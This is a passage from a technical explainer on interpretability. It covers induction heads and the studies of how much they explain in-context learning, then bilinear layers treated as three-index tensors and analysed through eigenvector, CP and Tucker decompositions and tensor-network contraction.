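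A standard test for induction heads would also have missed the error. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) runs this test by giving a model the same 1,000 tokens twice in a row. The score is the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. The average leaves out the last token, where the published code fails, so that code would score almost exactly 1. Changing a late token and checking that the earlier rows stay the same would catch the error.

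### Marking which end is which

All four versions in the table above have the same drawing if the wires are plain. Both wires of P, the previous-token matrix, index tokens, so P is square, like every attention pattern. Swapping its wires doesn't show in the drawing, and the einsum runs without the size error that a swap would cause for most matrices in a network.

An asymmetric shape, such as the box with a nook, helps if the nook always marks the query end. Taylor's triangles would not help here because both wires have the same size.

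Labels help more, especially if they name the role of a wire instead of numbering it. With the match matrix left out, since it is an identity, the correct contraction of x, x and P is

```
'dst word, prev word, src prev -> dst src'
```

P's query index comes first, and the source token is the query because it receives a copy of the token before it, so P's labels have to be `src prev`. The published code has the equivalent of `prev src` instead, a mistake that someone who knows the order of P's indices can spot.

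*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) writes attention weights with an arrow from the attending token to the attended token. Information moves the other way. An arrow on a position wire could reasonably show either direction, so anyone drawing a diagram has to state which one the arrows show.

### How much trained induction heads explain

The hand-built circuit shows that two heads are enough for induction, and which products of weights to check in a trained model. It is not evidence that training produces these weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit of previous-token and induction heads does suffice in trained two-layer models without MLP blocks, but the mechanism in larger models is more complex. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents one way to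 study the mechanism in those models, by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour rather than their weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises the score of the token it attends to. Taylor's plot covers only the attention part of this definition.

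Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that such heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning usually means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but they measured something broader, the difference between the loss at the 500th token and at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared early in training, at the same time as the loss difference improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at another time, the timing of the improvement changed too. They considered the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

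Later work has mostly separated the two meanings of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples and measured how much inserting a head's average output from intact prompts restored the right answer. Then they removed the top heads of each kind in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replacing each head's output with its average.

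Accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Some heads score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures, which had made induction heads look more important than they were. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. By contrast, the loss difference depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, though this gap shrank as the models grew.

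Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. As position in the text increased, the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. This makes sense for a copying mechanism, since later positions have more text to copy from.

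Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model can learn tasks from examples with much less induction. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model no training signal wherever copying the continuation of an earlier token pair would give the right answer, which excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's.

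The altered model could still do tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as naming the capital of a country after seeing other countries and their capitals. Averaged over 34 such tasks, it got 19.5 percent right, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1 against 15.1 percent. The sudden improvement in the loss difference also vanished from the ordinary model once Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that copying could predict. That weakens Olsson and colleagues' argument from timing, because the jump mostly reflected copying. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for induction heads, since the altered model still had some, though they were fewer and weaker. The main results also come from one training run per model, and accuracy was low in both.

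Induction heads matter a great deal when the task is to continue a repeated pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. MLP blocks can matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models on a copying task and found that removing the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head did at least as much harm as removing the head.

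The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a separate component for copying, which is an alternative to induction heads. At 1.7 billion parameters, they repeated random sequences better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15, on sequences of length 128. Trained heads can also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the induction scores of all heads in two Pythia models. The scores mostly changed in the same direction in the 14-million-parameter model, but in the 160-million-parameter model some heads became much weaker while others became stronger.

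## A bilinear layer as a three-index tensor

The path expansion of the two-layer transformer had no MLP blocks, because the GELU inside each block sits in a bubble that the expansion can't cross. A bilinear layer is an MLP block without such a function. It multiplies its input x by two matrices, W and V, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and brings the product back to the size of the residual stream with a third matrix, D:

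$$y = D\,\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$$

The sign ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, recommended the layer to interpretability researchers because shapes and wires alone can describe it. Noam Shazeer had already tried it in language models in 2020 while looking for MLP blocks that would improve text prediction.

### Two copies of x and a dot

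An entrywise product is a copy tensor with three wires, so the drawing is:

```
              ┌──[W]── j ──[x]
i ──[D]── h ──●
              └──[V]── k ──[x]
```

Wire h runs over the hidden units, and the dot means that W, V and D share the same hidden unit in every term of the sum. In code, the layer is the einsum `'ih,hj,hk,j,k->i'`. The drawing has no bubble, so a reader may contract it in any order. The layer is still nonlinear in x, because x goes in twice and the entries of the two copies multiply each other. Doubling x therefore quadruples y. If the two right-hand ends held different vectors, the output would be linear in each, which is why the layer is called bilinear.

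Taking both copies of x away leaves three open wires, which belong to the tensor

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih}\, W_{hj}\, V_{hk} .$$

For a residual stream of size 768, T has 768³ = 452,984,832 entries. With 3,072 hidden units, as in GPT-2's MLP blocks, the factors D, W and V together have 3 · 768 · 3,072 = 7,077,888 entries, exactly 1/64 as many. A program needs to store only the factors.

Sharkey explains the advantage over a ReLU layer with what he calls a modifier vector, which is the same as the gates in the redrawn ReLU network. We have to run a ReLU layer to find out which gates are open. In a bilinear layer, Vx acts as the gates. Because Vx is a linear function of the input, we can tell from the weights alone which inputs raise or lower each gate.

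He also extends the path expansion through a bilinear layer in a one-layer transformer. Each of the layer's two input wires can carry the embedding or the output of any head, so twelve heads give 13 · 13 = 169 pairs of routes, or 91 ignoring order. The attention patterns still contain softmax, so the expansion treats them as given, and his equations leave out layer normalisation.

### The part that cancels

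Take one hidden unit whose row of W is w = (1, 1) and whose row of V is v = (1, −1). It computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). In the drawing, x sits on either side of the outer product of w and v,

$$w\,v^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At x = (3, 2) the unit gives 5 · 1 = 5. The matrix gives one product per entry, 9 − 6 + 6 − 4, which is also 5. The −6 and the 6 come from the two off-diagonal entries, which multiply x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. Those are the same number, so the two terms cancel for every input. Only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output, and we can replace each entry by their average. This is symmetrising, and it amounts to averaging the matrix with its transpose:

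$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix gives 9 − 4 = 5 as well, and anyone can read off it that the unit computes x₁² − x₂².

Wires j and k both end in x, so crossing them changes T but not y. Each slice of T with i fixed is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that changes sign when rows and columns swap, and only the symmetric part therefore affects the output. For the layer of size 768, the symmetric part has 226,787,328 independent entries, about half of the total.

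Two layers with different weights can thus compute the same function. For example, one hidden unit can compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and two hidden units can compute the same function as x₁ · x₁ − x₂ · x₂. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the similarity of two networks by the cosine of the angle between their symmetrised tensors, with a weighting that matches an average over random Gaussian inputs. For the two layers above, the cosine is 0.71 between the raw matrices and exactly 1 after symmetrising.

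They tried the measure on a single bilinear layer trained to do modular addition. The layer reached perfect accuracy on the training examples almost at once, and its accuracy on new examples later jumped from chance to perfect. The similarity between checkpoints showed that the weights kept reorganising long after that jump, and the layer settled into its final solution only near the end of training.

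Without a bias, a bilinear layer can't tell x from −x, because the two minus signs cancel. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, left biases out of all but one of their experiments and saw no loss in performance. Where a bias does matter, the appended 1 from the dense network works here too. Adding a bias of 1 to the first factor of the example gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)(x₁ − x₂), and the symmetric matrix grows to

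$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & -1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row and column each hold half of every coefficient in the linear terms, x₁ − x₂. The corner holds the constant, which is zero because the second factor has no bias.

### Eigenvectors of an output direction

A matrix is much easier to study than a tensor with three wires, and fixing a direction u on the output wire leaves a matrix. In a classifier, u might be the direction that raises the score of one class. In the drawing, u caps wire i:

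```
            [u]
             │
            [D]
             │
j ──[W]── h ─●─ h ──[V]── k
```

The result, once symmetrised, is a matrix Q with two input wires, and $x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x$ is the amount of u in the layer's output. Pearce and colleagues then find the eigenvectors of Q, a method that *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had introduced a few months before. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor. A symmetric matrix has a full set of them at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues, so

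$$x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x = \sum_m \lambda_m\, (e_m \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of its dot product with the input, and there are no cross terms. The diagram matches the one for the singular value decomposition of an attention head, except that the same matrix appears on both sides and the eigenvalues on the dot may be negative.

To see it with numbers, add a second hidden unit to the example, with w = (1, 0) and v = (1, 4), and let u count both units once. The second unit computes x₁(x₁ + 4x₂), so

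$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 3, for the direction (2, 1), and −2, for the direction (1, −2). At x = (3, 2), the two hidden units give 5 + 33 = 38. With both eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the first contributes 3 · 12.8 = 38.4 and the second contributes −2 · 0.2 = −0.4. So almost the entire output comes from the part of the input along (2, 1).

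That ranks the directions for this input. The eigenvalues alone rank them for the matrix Q. Dropping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q of a given rank. The two rankings can disagree. At x = (1, −2), the first eigenvector contributes nothing and the second gives the whole output, −10. Franco and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with the singular vectors of attention heads.

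Another limitation, which Pearce and colleagues point out, is that eigenvectors have to be at right angles even when the network's own features are not. Suppose an output is x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)². It responds to two directions that are 45 degrees apart, but its matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the eigenvectors are (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Neither matches a direction that the hidden units use. This hardly matters when one eigenvalue dominates, but when many are similar in size it could make the eigenvectors useless as labels, even though the full decomposition still reproduces the layer exactly.

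### CP and Tucker as drawings

We can only fix u if we already have a u to use. The alternative is to decompose the whole tensor, and the two usual decompositions generalise the singular value decomposition in different ways.

```
CP                              Tucker

         ┌──[W]── j                       ┌──[A]── j
i ──[D]──●                      i ──[C]──[G]
         └──[V]── k                       └──[B]── k
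```

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of outer products of three vectors, one for each wire. In the drawing, each index value at the dot corresponds to one term of the sum. The Tucker decomposition replaces the dot with a small core tensor G, whose entries can all be nonzero. Vectors from different terms can then combine, and the three inner wires can have different sizes. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) describes the choice as one between simple computation in many dimensions and complex computation in few.

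A bilinear layer is a CP decomposition with factors D, W and V and one term per hidden unit. With 3,072 hidden units, the number of terms is fixed at 3,072 before training, and training fits the factors. A Tucker layer with about the same number of parameters could have a core with 192 values on each wire. That core has 192³ = 7,077,888 entries, as many as the three CP factors together, and the layer also needs three matrices to connect the core to the residual stream.

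The dot is what makes the CP factors worth reading. On a Tucker wire, one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse and let the core absorb one of them, which is the gauge freedom met in attention heads. A general matrix can't pass through a dot, so only rescaling and reordering the terms remain free, provided the decomposition is unique in the first place. Tarasov and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this, due to Kruskal. For three wires it requires

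$$k_D + k_W + k_V \ge 2R + 2,$$

where R is the number of terms. Each factor contributes one vector to every term, and its k is the largest number such that any k of those vectors are linearly independent. No k can exceed 768 here, so the guarantee runs out at 1,151 terms, well short of 3,072 hidden units. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the factors of a real layer may be unique anyway. But even a unique decomposition of T wouldn't make the hidden units unique, because the function fixes only the symmetric part of T. The layers with one and two hidden units above are an example.

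The CP rank is the smallest possible number of terms. For a matrix, the singular value decomposition finds the rank quickly, because one can subtract the largest term, then the next largest, until nothing is left. With three wires, subtracting the best single term can leave a remainder that is no simpler than the original. Computing the CP rank is NP-hard, and Taylor notes that in practice people choose the number of terms by hand and fit them step by step. General upper limits on the rank are also loose. For a tensor with three wires of size 768, the limit is 589,824.

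A best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist. The 2 by 2 by 2 tensor, indexed from 0, whose entries are 1 where exactly one index is 1 and 0 elsewhere has rank 3. It can be approximated with two terms, 10 times the triple outer product of (1, 0.1) with itself minus 10 times that of (1, 0). The entries that should be 1 are 1, and the largest error is 0.1. With 100 in place of 10 and 0.01 in place of 0.1, the largest error is 0.01. Continuing this way brings the error as close to zero as we like, while the two terms grow without limit and nearly cancel. No pair of terms is the best one, because a rank-3 tensor can't be matched exactly with two terms. Fitting such a decomposition to a trained network could therefore produce two enormous terms that mean nothing separately.

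When Pearce and colleagues had no output direction to start from, they avoided these problems by grouping the two input wires into one thick wire. This turns T into an ordinary matrix, with 768 rows and 589,824 columns in the running example, so the singular value decomposition applies. Each term in the decomposition pairs an output direction with a matrix over the inputs, and that matrix has its own eigenvectors. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5.

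### Handwritten digits

That model is one of several small image classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Each model has an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and a matrix that scores the ten classes. The last matrix gives one output direction per class, and the embedding weights turn an eigenvector back into an image.

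Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 are non-negligible. The first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the curve at the bottom. Negative eigenvectors often mark strokes that would make the image a different digit. For example, the strongest one for 4 marks the stroke that would turn it into a 9. For clothing, the eigenvectors look like edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

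It is easy to read too much into pictures like these, so checks are important. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size, so they aren't accidents of the starting weights. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. Pearce and colleagues also examined individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 got about equal positive scores for 5, 6 and 8, and the model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

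Another test used the eigenvectors to build masks that fool the model when added to the images. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with a chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other top eigenvectors. Computing it took no training and no runs of the model. Accuracy fell much further than with a scrambled copy of the mask, and the model mistook more images for the chosen digit. In a model trained without noise on its inputs, the eigenvectors gave weight to pixels at the edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1 percent of the examples. A mask placed only on those pixels also worked.

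Noise during training made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects their number. According to the main text, noise lowers the rank, but in the appendix measurements, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it.

Stephen Casper had set a challenge in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a certain picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Others had already worked out the rule from Casper's network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, this time with biases because the model has to compare the resemblance with a threshold. They looked at the direction "true" minus "false" and found that one eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. The task suits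 this method because a squared dot product is large both for a pattern and for its opposite, so a single eigenvector computes almost exactly this rule. The method doesn't help with Casper's original network, which isn't bilinear.

### What "not" does in a small language model

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which directions inside the network matter. Pearce and colleagues looked for them in the inputs and outputs of the MLP blocks of a six-layer bilinear transformer, which has about 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list of directions called features.

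One output feature in layer 4 responds to words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe". Where the model would otherwise predict a negative word next, "not" makes it predict a positive one. A second feature does the reverse, and the two point in almost opposite directions. The matrix Q for the first feature has two eigenvalues far from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66.

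The two values nearly match in size and differ in sign, and that is what a product looks like. If n is the amount of negation in the input and b measures how far the input leans towards a negative word, then

$$(n + b)^2 - (n - b)^2 = 4nb .$$

When only one of the two is present, the squares are equal and cancel. When both are present, the first square is larger and the feature turns on. So the layer computes something close to a logical AND, which a researcher can find in the weights. The first hidden unit in the worked example is the same case, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

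The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activation only roughly. The correlation is 0.66 where the feature is active and 0.76 for large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so a broader check on three models is stronger evidence. The largest has 335 million parameters and was trained on web text. The average correlation between the approximation and the true activation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and most features were above 0.75 with two.

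A correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and the correlations are measured only on inputs where the feature is active. They also depend heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the last. From the shortest training run to the longest, the average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A feature that seems too complicated for a few eigenvectors to describe may therefore just be badly trained.

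### Performance against ordinary layers

The image experiments compare bilinear models only with one another. For ordinary layers the comparison comes from language, where the rivals are gated layers. These also multiply two linear functions of the input, but first apply a function to one of them, ReLU in a ReGLU layer and Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, in a SwiGLU layer. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models of about 30 million parameters on the children's stories and measured the loss:

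| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6 percent less data, but each step took longer, and at equal training time the difference disappeared. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, bilinear layers also did slightly worse than SwiGLU, though they beat plain ReLU layers. Sharkey points out that those models had only about 120 million parameters.

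Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested models of up to about 500 million parameters. He trained four models on web text until each reached a loss of 3.0, and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. Replacing the softmax in the attention heads as well took about 4 percent more batches. He estimates that the full replacement is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better, because the training set-up favoured the standard design and the standard attention ran on faster code. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the replacements did much worse. Tarasov and colleagues put today's production models at tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the models in any of these experiments.

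### Few deployed models are bilinear

Tarasov and colleagues describe the gated layer, usually with Swish or GELU, as the standard MLP block of modern language models. A method that needs bilinear layers therefore doesn't apply to those models, and a lab would have to train a new model to use it.

One reply is that gated layers are close relatives. Swish multiplies a number z by sigmoid(z), which rises from 0 for very negative z to 1 for very positive z. A SwiGLU hidden unit therefore computes

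$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x),$$

which is a bilinear unit times a number between 0 and 1. In the drawing, the dot gets a fourth wire, and on it hangs a vector of these numbers. Freezing that vector for one input leaves a bilinear layer that gives exactly the right output there. The frozen numbers change with every input, though, so the eigenvectors would describe one input at a time, and reading a layer for all inputs at once was the attraction.

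Pearce and colleagues removed the dependence through further training. Swish has a version with an adjustable constant β, which multiplies z by sigmoid(βz). At β = 0 the sigmoid is one half for every input, and the layer is bilinear. They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million more tokens of text, lowering β to 0 over the first 120 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that had the same extra training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. This conversion takes much less compute than training from scratch. However, the eigenvectors explain the converted model, and the experiment doesn't test how much of that explanation also applies to the original.

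*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and puts the quadratic part into the autoencoder. An ordinary feature is a single direction, but a quadratic feature can be a sum such as x₁² + x₂², which responds equally to every direction in a plane, so one feature can represent a whole circle of related activations. Such shapes were common in the activations of language models. The individual directions varied between training runs, but the subspace they span was consistent. The method works on any model, but it describes only the activations, not how the MLP weights produced them.

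The remaining option is to approximate GELU or Swish by a polynomial, which turns an ordinary layer into a sum of multilinear terms of increasing order. A commenter on Riggs's post recalled that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried something like this in 2022 without publishing it. Riggs concluded from a podcast in which Redwood mentions the work that Redwood had used tensor diagrams to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders, and that the number of terms had grown exponentially. He expects the approach to fail on purely bilinear transformers for the same reason.

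## A deep network made only of multilinear layers

A deep polynomial network has far too many terms to list, but a tensor diagram can represent them all without writing them out. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) use this representation in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* to analyse a whole stack of bilinear layers from its weights.

### Eight copies of the input

Let layer 1 compute a = x₁² − x₂² and b = x₁x₂, let layer 2 compute c = ab, and let layer 3 compute d = c². At x = (3, 2), the values are a = 5, b = 6, c = 30 and d = 900. Doubling x multiplies a and b by 4, c by 16 and d by 256. Each layer multiplies two copies of what the layer below produced, so the degree of the polynomial doubles every time, from 2 to 4 to 8. In the drawing, the copying makes a tree:

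```
                 i
                 │
               [T3]
          ┌──────┴──────┐
        [T2]          [T2]
       ┌──┴──┐       ┌──┴──┐
     [T1]  [T1]    [T1]  [T1]
     ┌┴┐   ┌┴┐     ┌┴┐   ┌┴┐
     x x   x x     x x   x x
```

Shapes with the same label are copies of the same three-index tensor, one per bilinear layer. Without the eight copies of x, the diagram is a tensor with eight input wires and one output wire. Dooms and colleagues' main model has 256 values on each input wire and ten outputs, so this tensor has 10 · 256⁸ entries, or about 1.8 × 10²⁰. At four bytes each, they would take up about 740 million terabytes. The three layers that define the tensor have only about 400,000 weights. Another layer would double the number of input wires but add about 130,000 weights.

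Without a constant, every term of the output has degree exactly 8, so the network can't compute x₁. Dooms and colleagues therefore append a 1 to the input of every layer, as in the dense network, which allows terms of every degree up to 8. The 1 also lets a layer pass a value through unchanged, because 1 · x₁ is a product of two inputs.

### Which order to contract in

As with the ten-tensor ladder, the order of contraction changes the number of multiplications but not the result. Contracting two tensors takes one multiplication for every combination of values on the wires involved. Let A be a 1000 by 10 matrix, B a 10 by 1000 matrix and v a vector of length 1000. Multiplying A by B first takes 1000 · 10 · 1000 = 10 million multiplications, and applying the result to v takes another million. Multiplying B by v first takes 10,000, and multiplying A by the result takes another 10,000. The second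 order takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 11 million because it never builds the 1000 by 1000 matrix.

The efficient way to contract the tree is to start at the leaves. Contracting T1 with two copies of x gives a vector of 256 numbers, and the other three copies of T1 give the same vector, so a program computes it once. Continuing upwards is the ordinary way of running the network. Starting at the top instead would create a tensor with 43 billion entries as soon as T3 was joined to both copies of T2.

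Reordering can also reduce the work in attention that has no softmax. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, by Riggs, uses bilinear attention, which multiplies two score matrices entry by entry to get the attention pattern. Building the pattern for n tokens takes work proportional to n² times the head size. Without a softmax bubble around the scores, a program can combine the keys with the values first and never build the pattern. The work is then proportional to n times the cube of the head size, which is less once n exceeds the square of the head size. For a head of size 128, that happens at 16,384 tokens, although the post mistakenly gives 1,600. The derivation also omits the causal mask, which a running sum over positions could replace. The drawback is that the pattern's rank can't exceed the square of the head size.

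Finding the best order remains NP-hard even when the goal is only the best time complexity, not the fewest multiplications, according to *NP-Hardness of Tensor Network Contraction Ordering* (2023). The problem is easier for trees. Stoian (2022) shows in *On the Optimal Linear Contraction Order for Tree Tensor Networks* that they have optimal linear orders, which contract the other tensors into one growing tensor, one at a time.

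Some diagrams take too much computation to contract even in the best order. *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016) explains why by turning a puzzle into a diagram. The puzzle is to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. The diagram has a copy tensor at each point and, on each connection, a matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. A value on a wire stands for a colour. The copy tensor gives all wires at a point the same colour, and the matrix contributes a 0 whenever two neighbours match. Each valid colouring therefore adds 1 to the sum, and the contraction counts the valid colourings. For a triangle, the diagram is a loop of three of these matrices, and its value is 6 with three colours and 0 with two.

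Deciding whether a colouring exists is NP-complete and counting colourings is #P-complete, so contracting arbitrary diagrams exactly is at least as hard. Loops cause the difficulty. Without them, each new point only has to differ from one neighbour, so there are q · (q − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ways to colour n points with q colours. Physicists still have no single best method for networks with loops, according to *A Block Belief-Propagation Algorithm for the Contraction of Tensor-Networks* (2026), and must trade accuracy for speed.

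### Tensor trains and controlled cuts

The simplest tree is a chain, which physicists and numerical analysts call a tensor train. Each tensor has one free wire and is joined to its neighbours:

```
[A]──[B]──[C]──[D]──[E]
 │    │    │    │    │
```

The ten-tensor ladder was two of these trains, each with five tensors, joined at their free wires. A train with eight free wires of size 256 and inner wires of size 20 needs about 625,000 numbers. You can turn any tensor into a train by repeatedly grouping its wires into two thick ones and splitting off one tensor with a singular value decomposition. But for a tensor with eight wires of size 256, the middle inner wire could need a size of over 4 billion, so the format saves space only for tensors with a simple enough structure. Eigel, Miranda and colleagues extend the format in *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* by composing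 functions that are each stored as a train, and their construction can encode deep networks of fixed width.

Shrinking an inner wire means deciding which of its values to drop, and the size of the numbers next to the wire can mislead. Take the product of two diagonal matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

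Suppose the wire between them can keep only one of its two values. Judging by the right-hand matrix, we would keep the value with the 3 and drop the value with the 1, but that removes the 10 from the product.

Gauge freedom lets us fix this by moving the 1 and the 10 from the left matrix into the right one, which leaves the identity on the left and the numbers 3 and 10 on the right. The 3 is now the smaller number, so it is the one to drop, and dropping it causes an error of exactly 3 in the product. Multiplying by the identity doesn't change the size of the error because the identity preserves the length of every vector, and any other length-preserving matrix would work too. In a long chain, we start at one end, split each tensor into a length-preserving part and a remainder, and multiply the remainder into the next tensor. When this sweep reaches a wire, the singular values there measure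 the error that dropping them causes in the whole tensor.

### The algorithm on a small network

Dooms and colleagues apply the same idea to trees, in an algorithm whose three steps are orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. In our example, layer 1 computes a = x₁² − x₂² and b = x₁x₂ as before, and layer 2 computes y = a² + 3b².

Orthogonalisation works from the input to the output. Grouping the two input wires of layer 1 into one thick wire turns its symmetrised tensor into a matrix with one row per output:

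$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are at right angles and have lengths √2 and 1/√2. Dividing each row by its length makes the layer length-preserving, going from its output wire to the thick input wire. The lengths move up into layer 2, twice each, because two copies of the wire arrive there. With â and b̂ for the rescaled values, layer 2 becomes

$$y = 2\hat a^2 + 1.5\,\hat b^2 .$$

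If the rows are not at right angles, the RQ decomposition, a standard factorisation, separates out the length-preserving part. Layer 2 is now the row (2, 0, 0, 1.5), whose length is 2.5. Moving this factor of 2.5 to the output leaves only length-preserving tensors below it.

Diagonalisation works back down from the output. For each wire, the algorithm joins the network to its own mirror image everywhere except at that wire, which leaves a matrix with two open wires, called the Gram matrix. This diagram has loops, but they are easy to contract. Everything below the chosen wire preserves lengths, so it cancels against its mirror image and leaves bare wires. Only the part above the wire is left to compute, and the Gram matrix of the wire above already contains most of that. In the example, the Gram matrix for the wire between the layers is

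$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of G are the directions on the wire, and the eigenvalues are the squares of their singular values. The eigenvalues add up to 6.25, the square of 2.5, so the direction of a accounts for 64 percent of the squared size of the tensor and the direction of b for the rest. Ranking the directions by layer 2's original weights, 1 for a and 3 for b, would have reversed their order. The copies of a layer are identical, so each layer needs only one Gram matrix, however many copies the tree has.

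Truncation removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues from every copy of the wire. Dropping b leaves y ≈ a², with an error of 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60 percent. The error is this large because the example has only two directions and both matter. If hundreds of directions have tiny eigenvalues, removing them all adds little error.

Dooms and colleagues also bound the total error. A three-layer tree has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 wires to shorten, counting the embedding's and the one before the output matrix. If shortening each wire loses at most ε²/15 of the squared size, the whole tensor changes by at most a fraction ε. This guarantee requires the plain sum of the eigenvalues of G, but the printed formula squares them again before adding, which understates the loss. For example, if one eigenvalue is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01, those hundred make up half of the tensor's squared size, but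 the printed formula gives 1 percent.

Even when corrected, the bound applies to the weights, not the predictions. At x = (3, 2), a² contributes 25 to the example network's output and 3b² contributes 108, so truncation drops the larger part. The ranking treats all directions in the input space equally, although real inputs are not spread evenly across them. Dooms and colleagues list incorporating the dataset as ongoing work.

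Running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of the wire size. Dooms and colleagues consider memory the main bottleneck, since each layer becomes a full three-index tensor. That tensor holds 17 million numbers at 256 values per wire and would hold 69 billion at 4,096.

### Reading house numbers

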